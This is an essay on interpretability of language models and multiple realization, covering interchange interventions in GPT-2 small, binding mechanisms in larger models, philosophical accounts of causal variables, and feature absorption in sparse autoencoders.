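The output always equals x. The unit h₁ varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, and h₂ would affect the output but never varies, so only h₃ carries information about x to the output. Suppose the base input is x = 1 and the source input is x = 5. Swapping h₃ changes the pattern (1, 0, 1) to (1, 0, 5), and the output is 5, as expected. But the output is also 5 if we instead swap the sum h₁ + h₂ and leave the difference h₁ − h₂ and the unit h₃ alone. The sum becomes 5 and the difference stays at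 1, so the pattern is (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This swap succeeds although neither h₁ nor h₂ normally carries any information to the output.

Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 small. Between its attention layers, the model has MLP layers of 3,072 units each. Each MLP layer adds its result to the residual stream, a running total of 768 numbers from which all later layers read. Because an MLP layer maps 3,072 dimensions to 768, at least three quarters of the dimensions in its activation space have no effect on the rest of the model.

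They used distributed alignment search to find one direction for the subject's position in the MLP layer just after the S-inhibition heads, and another in the residual stream at the same point. They then swapped the activation along each direction between paired sentences that differed only in the order of the first two names, and measured how much of the logit difference between the names each swap removed. At 100%, the model on average favors neither name, and above 100% it on average favors the wrong one.

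| What they swapped | Logit difference removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| One direction in the MLP layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, minus its part with no effect | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| The whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| One direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, minus its part that name movers can't read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |

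Makelov and colleagues found that swapping the whole MLP layer made the model slightly more confident in the right answer, but swapping a single direction in that layer removed almost half the logit difference. Most of this effect disappeared when they removed the part of the direction that is disconnected from the rest of the network. The direction in the residual stream easily passed the same checks. After replacing the MLP layer's weights with random numbers, they found a direction in that layer with a stronger effect. They call the successful swap in the MLP layer an "interpretability illusion".

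### Is it an illusion?

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the label "illusion". They call such cases facts about how networks represent things, and argue that the proposed test rejects good explanations along with bad ones. In the three-unit network, h₃ is the obvious place to look for x. Part of the h₃ direction is disconnected from the output, because raising h₃ by 2 and lowering h₂ by 1 leaves the output unchanged. When Wu and colleagues remove that part and repeat the swap from 1 to 5, the output is only 1.8, so the test would reject even h₃.

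This calculation depends on the direction's length. Removing the disconnected part shortens the direction, and Wu and colleagues use it at its reduced length. If we first rescale it to length 1, as one normally does when swapping along a direction, the output is 5 and h₃ passes. But the sum of h₁ and h₂ then passes too, because the network has only one output, and any direction that affects that output reduces to the same direction once the disconnected part is gone. The three-unit network is therefore too small to show whether the test works.

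Wu and colleagues' objection to the GPT-2 evidence is harder to dismiss. The swap in the MLP layer changed only 4.2% of the answers, which they regard as a null result. They also point out that a swap can remove a large share of the logit difference with no important effect. If the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, about half the difference is gone but the answer is the same. Makelov and colleagues defend their measure by arguing that several parts of a network often contribute to one signal, so three parts with an effect of this size would together change the answer.

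Wu and colleagues' experiments agree with Makelov's on the main facts. IIA for the position variable was about 70% in the residual stream after the same layer, but only 4% in the MLP layer. The attention heads put the variable in the residual stream. IIA was 11% before that layer's attention, and the attention output alone reached 48%. No single head in the layer scored above 0%, and the two most important heads together stayed below 20%. Mueller and colleagues matched position with a few whole heads, but they used a different measure. A head can noticeably shift the model's output scores without changing its answer, and IIA counts only changed answers.

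### Which patterns are realizers?

The dispute is partly about the word "illusion", but it also bears on which activation patterns count as realizers. Suppose a value map labels each activation pattern of the MLP layer "subject first" or "subject second" by its projection onto Makelov's direction. The label "subject first" then covers both patterns from ordinary sentences and patterns produced by swaps. Swapping the whole layer puts in a pattern from an ordinary sentence, which doesn't move the answer toward the wrong name. Swapping only the one direction produces a pattern with the same label that does. Because the two groups have different effects, success with one is no evidence about the other, just as finding green jadeite is no evidence that nephrite is green.

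In the residual stream, the two groups behave alike. The whole swap removes 124% of the logit difference and the single direction removes 141%, so here the swapped patterns are fairly representative of the natural ones.

Comparing the two kinds of swap also gives a sensible result for the three-unit network. Swapping in the whole layer from x = 5 gives an output of 5, and so does swapping in the sum h₁ + h₂. The pattern (3, 2, 1) passes on the same total as the natural pattern (5, 0, 5), so judged by its effects it counts equally well as a realizer of "x is 5". Wu and colleagues are right about this example, and Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction is artificial, since in rotated coordinates the mixed direction can play the role of h₃. The MLP layer is different because the position signal normally passes around it, through the residual stream.

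Interchange interventions that swap a whole layer stay, by construction, within the range of patterns that inputs produce. Wu and colleagues say this of interchange interventions in general, but a swap along one direction can leave that range. In the three-unit network, one such swap produces (3, 2, 1), which no input produces.

Makelov and colleagues also consider that the MLP layer may really contain two signals about position that normally cancel. They can't rule this out, but they think it unlikely because similar directions should exist in almost any MLP layer that lies between two communicating parts of a model. Even if the two signals are real, together they normally have no net effect on the answer, so a researcher who predicts the model's normal behavior from that layer will be wrong.

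### Who loves pie?

A model has little to track when a sentence mentions only two people. In longer texts it must also track which person goes with which object, which researchers call binding. For example, given "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie", a model should output "Ann" when asked who loves pie.

The usual account relies on position. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, call the general mechanism a "lookback". The model gathers information about a group, such as Ann and pie, at the group's last word. When a question comes, it attends back to that word and uses one member of the group to retrieve the other. Prakash's team found that the model locates the group by its position in the list, though they tested this only on lists of two or three groups.

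Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tried longer lists, and designed pairs of texts in which different mechanisms would lead to different answers. In a short version, the base is "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?" The source is "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?" They copied the state at the last word from the source into the base. The answer then depends on what that state contains:

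| What the state contains | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|
| A position (the second group) | jam |
| The name in the question (Ann) | ale |
| A pointer to the answer itself (pie) | pie |
| Nothing relevant | tea |

Gur-Arieh and colleagues call these mechanisms positional, lexical and reflexive. The reflexive one isn't redundant, because a language model processes text from left to right. In "Ann loves pie", it processes "Ann" before "pie", so it can't store "pie" with "Ann" for later use. To answer "Who loves pie?" it therefore needs another way to retrieve "Ann".

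A swap that produces "pie" might have copied the answer rather than a pointer to it. A further test used a source whose answer, "cod", didn't appear in the base. Swapping at the same layer as before did not make the model output "cod", so the state there held a pointer, which had nothing to point to in the base. Swapping one layer later did make the model output "cod", because by then the state held the answer.

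In lists of 20 groups, Gemma-2 (2 billion parameters) relied almost entirely on the positional mechanism for the first and last groups, but in the middle of the list that mechanism accounted for only about 20% of the model's answers. Many other answers came from groups near the right position, as if the positional information were only approximate. In the middle of the list, the lexical mechanism accounted for most of the remaining answers when the answer was the last item in its group, and the reflexive mechanism did when the answer was the first item. When the answer was in between, the model used both.

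Gur-Arieh and colleagues saw this pattern in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and tested two of them on all ten of their tasks. They also fitted a model with all three mechanisms to Gemma-2's answers, and its match to those answers averaged 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1. A model using position alone scored 0.44, worse than the 0.50 for guessing evenly among the groups. When they added filler sentences between the groups, the mixture at first stayed much the same, but the lexical mechanism weakened as the filler grew. At about 10,000 tokens of filler, positional information had almost vanished from the first half of the list, except for the first group.

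### One variable or several?

In GPT-2 small, the name and position signals for the subject of a sentence are better described as two variables than as two realizers of one. Realizers in Fodor's and Kim's sense are alternatives, as jadeite and nephrite are, whereas both signals are present in every sentence. They always identify the same person in ordinary sentences, but when a swap makes them conflict, they push the model toward different answers.

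One step later there may be just one variable. The two signals together account for the whole average difference in the name movers' attention to "Mary" and "John", and their effects on the answer roughly add up. From then on, the answer depends on how much more the name movers attend to one name than to the other. Different mixtures of the two signals can produce the same difference in attention, so this variable has several realizers, but they all have the same effect on the answer. That is a good reason to count the variable as one kind, and it would apply equally to the carry in the invented adding network if the later layers used only the total of A and B.

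"Subject" is probably the wrong name for it. In the original test sentences, the subject was the only name that occurred twice, so the results couldn't show whether the model was tracking the subject or a repeated name. Wang and colleagues then put an extra sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", before the one in which John gives something away. John is still the subject, but now both names occur twice. The model preferred "John" to "Mary" 23.4% of the time, compared with 0.7% on the original sentences. When the extra sentence was about John instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the added length wasn't the cause. The model seems to depend heavily on repetition, and the evidence from the original sentences doesn't project to sentences that also repeat the indirect object.

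Binding raises the same problem on a larger scale. In an ordinary list, position, name and pointer all lead to the same answer, so "which group the question is about" looks like one variable. A researcher who swaps the model's internal states on a list of two groups, where every group is either first or last, will find that position explains nearly all of the results. But a prediction based on position alone will usually be wrong when the same model is asked about the tenth group of twenty.

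## When should one variable be split into several?

Suppose a researcher finds that position explains a language model's answers on short lists, but not for groups in the middle of long ones. They can keep the single variable "which group the question is about" and accept that its realizers differ. They can also replace it with narrower variables, such as "position" for groups near the ends of a list and "name in the question" for some groups in the middle. Kim's local reduction always splits such a variable, so human pain and reptile pain get separate laws. Within one network, the narrower variables would correspond to kinds of input instead of species, and the researcher would have to work out where one kind ends and the next begins.

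### When the realizer makes no difference

James Woodward holds, roughly, that one thing causes another if some intervention on the first would change the second. In *Explanatory autonomy* (2018), he asks when a broad description of a cause is good enough. His example is a pigeon that pecks at targets of any shade of red and at nothing else. The exact shade matters, since changing scarlet to sky blue stops the pecking. But once we know that the target is red, it makes no difference whether it is scarlet or maroon. Woodward calls this conditional irrelevance, meaning that the details stop mattering once an intervention has fixed the broader variable.

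We can write the same condition for a variable X in a network. Let E(r, b) be the effect we care about when the network runs on a base input b and we overwrite X's part of the activations with the pattern r. The realizers of X are conditionally irrelevant to E if

E(r, b) = E(r′, b)

for every base input b, every value x, and every two patterns r and r′ in the realizer set R(x). If the condition holds, a researcher can keep X as one variable and lose nothing that matters to E. If it fails, the patterns r and r′ that break it show where X might need splitting.

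This condition is much stronger than multiple realization, which requires only that some value have more than one realizer. Whether it holds also depends on E. In the equality network with the halved weight, for example, the condition holds on binary inputs when E is the answer but fails when E is the size of the output.

Woodward admits that complete irrelevance may be uncommon, and he accepts weaker versions. The details might matter only for a few rare values, or the condition might hold only within a certain range. For example, a gas with a given temperature and pressure behaves oddly only in molecular arrangements so exceptional that physicists can ignore them. The original equality network meets the condition only within a range, because it goes wrong when one pair's difference is far larger than the other's.

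A researcher can also keep the variable and add one detail. In *Batter(man)ing Fundamentalism* (2023), Woodward points out that the standard equations of fluid flow use almost nothing from the theory of molecules except a few numbers, such as viscosity. *Autonomy generalised* develops this into an account on which only some lower-level details matter. For the halved network, a researcher would keep "different" and record how strongly it is present, which is simpler than using two variables for the two realizers.

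### Just enough detail

Stephen Yablo introduced the pigeon example to argue that a cause should be proportional to its effect, including everything relevant and nothing irrelevant. "The scarlet color made the pigeon peck" is too specific, because any red would have made it peck. Woodward thinks this statement is true but incomplete, since it omits that the pigeon also pecks at maroon. He recommends choosing the variables that show more fully what the effect depends on. By this standard, "group A is active" is a poor explanation of carrying in the invented adding network, because A handles only some of the carries.

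Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, objects that this sort of advice can favor explanations so general that they are "virtually vacuous". Suppose the pigeon also pecks when someone tickles its chin or stimulates its brain with an electrode. Then "a red target or a tickle or a stimulated brain" covers more causes of pecking than "a red target", but it is a worse explanation. A network researcher could make the same mistake with a variable such as "whatever makes the model answer Mary".

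Woodward replies that the target's color and the tickling are different variables, not two values of one variable. An experimenter can change either without changing the other, and a blindfold would block the effect of the color but not of the tickling. A single variable combining the two can't represent what the blindfold does. The name and position signals in GPT-2 small also count as separate variables by this test, because researchers can reverse one without changing the other.

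The test is too easy to pass in a network, though, because anyone can overwrite any unit without changing the others in its layer. If independent change were enough to make two units separate variables, every unit would be its own variable. Conditional irrelevance allows us to group units together. Woodward says that it permits the broader variable but does not require it, since a full list of shades with a rule about which ones cause pecking describes the pigeon just as well.

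We may also need to split the same groups of units for one purpose but not for another. Suppose the later layers of the adding network use only the total activity of A and B. Then "carry" is enough to predict the tens digit. But if someone disables group A, the network will miss the carry in 7 + 8 and still get it right in 9 + 3. We need two variables to predict this.

### Breadth or depth?

Splitting a variable gains nothing when conditional irrelevance holds. When the realizers do differ, we still have to decide whether the difference is worth describing. Sober (1999), in *The Multiple Realizability Argument against Reductionism*, thinks there is no objective rule for deciding this. Scientists want both breadth and depth, and science has room for "both lumpers and splitters". In his example, each smoker inhales one of two carcinogens from cigarettes. "She smoked" and "she inhaled the first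 carcinogen" can both explain why someone has lung cancer. The second explanation might be more useful, because one carcinogen may be more dangerous than the other, and the two may cause tumors that respond to different treatments.

Ross (2020), in *Multiple Realizability from a Causal Perspective*, replies that Sober is wrong to focus on explaining single events, because Fodor was concerned with general patterns. Smoking accounts for nearly all the cases of lung cancer in a population, whereas any one carcinogen accounts for only some. Getting people to stop smoking would therefore prevent most of the cancers, many more than removing one carcinogen would. Ross concludes that the broad cause can be objectively better.

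Ross seems right about population-wide explanations that cite just one carcinogen. But someone who splits a variable usually keeps all the pieces. A complete list of carcinogens, with the effect of each, would cover the same cases as "smoking" and also show which cigarettes are most harmful. The broad variable has the advantage only if the carcinogens have similar effects, or if nobody can complete the list. Researchers studying a network may want both kinds of explanation anyway, such as a general account of how a model adds and an account of why it got 47 + 53 wrong on one occasion.

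### Averages hide the worst realizer

Sober also gives a formula for what happens when realizers differ. Let P be smoking, Q lung cancer, and A₁ and A₂ the two carcinogens. Then

Pr(Q | P) = Pr(Q | A₁) · Pr(A₁ | P) + Pr(Q | A₂) · Pr(A₂ | P).

The probability that smoking causes cancer is an average of the probabilities for the two carcinogens, weighted by how common each one is. Interchange intervention accuracy works in the same way. Suppose 95% of a researcher's swaps use one type of realizer and always succeed, and the other 5% use a second type and succeed only 20% of the time. The overall IIA is

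0.95 × 100% + 0.05 × 20% = 96%.

The hypothesis is nearly always wrong about the second type, even though most researchers would be pleased with its overall score of 96%. That score also depends on the mix of tests. If the swaps had been split evenly between the two types, the same network and hypothesis would have scored 60%.

A better practice is to sort the swaps by type of realizer and report the accuracy of the worst type along with the average. The types can come from the inputs, such as direct and relayed carries, or from the network, such as which attention heads supply the signal. Because each swap replaces the realizer from one input with the realizer from another, it is worth sorting by both the type removed and the type inserted. With two types, this gives four groups.

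The researcher should choose the types before looking at the results. If they sort the swaps by twenty unrelated properties and test each one with a 5% false alarm rate, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 64%. The researcher may then split a variable because of noise.

One can also fit an alignment map on one type of realizer and test it on another. If the map still works, the later layers probably respond to the same feature of both. If it fails, the network may still treat the two types alike, as the equality network shows. Suppose we leave out the four inputs whose first pair is (0, 1) and look for a single direction to swap. On the remaining inputs, swapping only h₁ gives an IIA of 100%, and so does swapping the sum h₁ + h₂ while leaving the difference alone. When we put the missing inputs back, the sum still scores 100%, but h₁ succeeds on only 16 of the 64 swaps whose source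 has (0, 1) as its first pair. The network treats the realizers (1, 0) and (0, 1) identically, and the h₁ map failed only because it fit the original data as well as the sum did. Before splitting the variable, a researcher should therefore fit another map on both types together and check whether it works.

### What splitting costs

Narrower variables have less evidence behind them. Of 100 random swaps in the example above, only about five would use the rare type. A type that fails 45% of the time will still pass five tests in a row about one time in twenty, so five successes are weak evidence that the type works reliably. Targeted sampling solves this problem only if the researcher knows how to produce the rare type.

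Splitting a variable is also useless if the narrower variables lead to the same predictions, like dividing emeralds into African and non-African ones. If we replaced "carry" with "carry when the first number is even" and "carry when the first number is odd", both might pass every test, but they wouldn't make the network's behavior any easier to predict, and we would have half the data for each.

### Combining several algorithms

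Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, build a method around this trade-off. They ask how to interpret a hypothesis with an IIA of 70%, which could be mostly right or completely misleading.

An IIA of about 70% can arise in different ways. The algorithm might be exactly right on a fixed 84% of inputs, with a swap failing whenever either of its two inputs is outside that group, which gives 0.84 × 0.84, or about 70%. Or each swap might have a 30% chance of failing, whatever its inputs. Restricting the hypothesis to certain inputs would make it fully accurate in the first case but wouldn't help in the second.

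Pîslar and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10. In the first four layers, the model still holds the three numbers separately, and by layer 11 it has added all of them. In the layers between, no informative hypothesis fits perfectly. The best hypothesis that involves any adding is that the model has summed the first two numbers, probably because it reads from left to right. They explain this by saying that the model represents different quantities on different inputs at a given layer. So they divide the inputs into groups and assign an algorithm to each.

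They first test every algorithm on swaps between every pair of the 1,000 inputs. For each algorithm, they rank the inputs by how well their swaps work and add them to a group one at a time, stopping before the group's IIA drops below a chosen threshold. They assign the largest group to its algorithm and repeat the process with the remaining inputs. Any input that no algorithm can handle goes to a trivial algorithm that computes the answer in one step, which always fits but doesn't explain how the model works. The "strength" of the combined hypothesis is the share of inputs that the trivial algorithm doesn't cover.

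They also tested a logic task with 64 possible inputs, such as "not (true and not false)". When they required an IIA of 100% in layer 10, no single algorithm covered more than half of the inputs, while two combinations of algorithms covered 75% and 88%. When they required an IIA of only 80%, every single algorithm covered all 64 inputs, so the combinations had no advantage. A researcher satisfied with 80% would therefore see no reason to split the variable.

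This is good evidence that one algorithm can be exactly right about part of a network's behavior and wrong about the rest, but weaker evidence that the groups are kinds. The paper illustrates the idea with a model that uses one order of addition when the first number is at most 3 and another when it is larger. The procedure, however, sorts inputs by their scores, and the inputs in a group need not have anything else in common. To predict how the model handles a new input, a researcher would need a rule for assigning it to a group, and would need to test that rule on inputs that weren't used to form the groups.

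The scores also cover only swaps within a group, so they don't show whether a partial sum from one group would work in another. Two groups might still be using the same variable.

### Words that a feature misses

Sparse autoencoders, which researchers use to find variables, sometimes split a variable without anyone choosing to. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to rebuild a model's activation patterns by adding up a few directions, called latents, from a long learned list. They hope that each latent represents one concept.

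*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) studies autoencoders for Gemma-2 (2 billion parameters). In one of them, latent 6510 appears to mean "starts with S". It is active on most words that begin with S, and as a classifier it scores 0.81, where 1 is perfect. But it is inactive on "short", even though the model can spell the word, and a different latent, 1085, is active instead.

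The reason is that the training penalizes the autoencoder for using many latents at once. "Short" always starts with S, so a faithful description of the word needs two latents. The autoencoder can get by with one if it adds the S direction to the latent for "short" and turns off the general S latent for that word:

| Word | One latent per concept | What the autoencoder learns |
|---|---|---|
| "sun" | "starts with S" | "starts with S" |
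| "short" | "starts with S" and "short" | "short", with the S direction added |

Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption. They reproduced it in a toy setting with one common feature and three rare ones. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder learned all four correctly. When they made one rare feature appear only with the common one, the latent for the common feature stopped responding whenever that rare feature was present. They also found absorption in every language-model autoencoder they tested, including hundreds that others had published.

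The evidence suggests that "starts with S" is a single variable in Gemma-2, rather than one variable for "short" and another for other words. Latent 1085 points about a fifth as much in the S direction as latent 6510 does, but it is about five times as active on "short", so it adds about the same amount of the S direction to the model's activations. When Chanin and colleagues removed that component from latent 1085, turning the latent off no longer had a significant effect on the model's spelling of "short". So the model uses the same part of the pattern in both cases, and the difference between the latents comes from the autoencoder. By Woodward's criterion, we should keep one variable and describe it with the shared direction.

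Not all such divisions are misleading. In another autoencoder, Chanin's team found separate latents for words starting with lowercase "l" and capital "L". They note that this split is easy to recognize, and that either one latent or two might be more useful depending on the purpose. The gap in latent 6510 is worse because no one would expect it from the label "starts with S".

*SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for autoencoders, calls such latents "gerrymandered" and gives the example of one that is active on 95% of words that start with S but misses an arbitrary 5%. It adds that absorption is often partial, with the main latent still weakly active while others make up the difference. Chanin's original measure did not count these cases.

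Several papers from 2026 try to build the relation between general and specific concepts into the autoencoder. One of them, *Tree SAE* (2026), illustrates absorption with a latent for female names that comes to represent "female name except for Lily". According to *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* (2026), the popular Matryoshka autoencoder makes latents switch off completely less often but still allows a softer form of absorption. The paper suggests that a full solution might require rethinking the penalty on using many latents.

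*HiPACE* (2026) goes further and predicts when a shared latent is cheaper than separate ones. Suppose k related concepts, such as "apple" and "pear", are active together, and each differs from the general concept "fruit" by an amount α. The paper's formula for the penalty at which the two options cost the same is

λ = α²k/(k − 1).

This result assumes that a single "fruit" latent incurs one penalty λ and leaves an error of α² for each of the k concepts, while k separate latents incur k penalties and leave no error. Setting α²k + λ equal to kλ gives the formula. For α = 0.5 and three concepts, the two losses are equal at λ = 0.375, and above that value a single latent gives the autoencoder a lower loss.

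*HiPACE* also calls this lumping "absorption", although in Chanin's example the specific latent takes over from the general one. In both cases, the autoencoder penalty that researchers choose partly determines how finely concepts are divided, so the number of latents is poor evidence of how many variables the model has. The evaluation in *HiPACE* is more relevant to whether the groupings are kinds, because it fixes its measures on one set of word families, then tests them on new families and compares real families with random groups of words.

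### Do many realizers make causal analysis hopeless?

Some people in AI safety think that multiple realization limits how well we can explain networks by intervening on their parts. Networks can represent the same concept with many different activation patterns, and they can reach the same answer another way when someone removes a part. A correct explanation that mentions particular parts may therefore become useless once the network relies on others.

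The backup heads in GPT-2 small show that this can happen. But having many realizers is not the problem by itself, as the temperature example showed. The argument is strongest when the set of realizers is open-ended, as when further training or a deliberate search produces patterns that nobody has sampled. Sorting swaps by type doesn't account for types that researchers have never seen.

New realizers cause more trouble for some definitions of a variable than for others. Suppose someone forces the pattern (0.5, 0.5) onto the first two units of the equality network. No input produces this pattern, and it is as far from (0, 0), which realizes "same", as from the two natural realizers of "different". A researcher who classifies patterns by their distance from known examples therefore can't classify it. But its total is 1, so the next layer treats it as "different", and a definition based on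 the total would classify it correctly. Definitions based on what the later layers use are less likely to fail on new realizers, but in a large network, finding out what those layers use is much harder.

McGrath and Russin (2024), in *Multiple Realizability and the Rise of Deep Learning*, criticize a different inference from the same premise. Many philosophers and psychologists have thought that if minds can run on many kinds of hardware, people who study the mind can ignore the brain. McGrath and Russin accept that psychological types are probably not identical to physical types, but deny that this makes the physical details uninformative. They compare the psychologist to someone trying to work out the rules of chess by watching a game. People can play chess with plastic pieces or with coconuts in the sand, so no physical property makes something a pawn. Still, if the eight pieces in the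 front row are all the same size and shape, that is a good clue that they move the same way.

Their argument is aimed at people who would ignore the implementation, but it also counts against giving up on causal analysis. Whether a network is worth studying depends on how well we can interpret it, not on how many other ways there are to do the same thing. We also have to examine or test the network to find out whether two realizers are interchangeable. McGrath and Russin concede that a set of mismatched coconuts would not offer the same clue. The two realizers of "different" in the equality network are like the coconuts, since only their effects show that they belong together.
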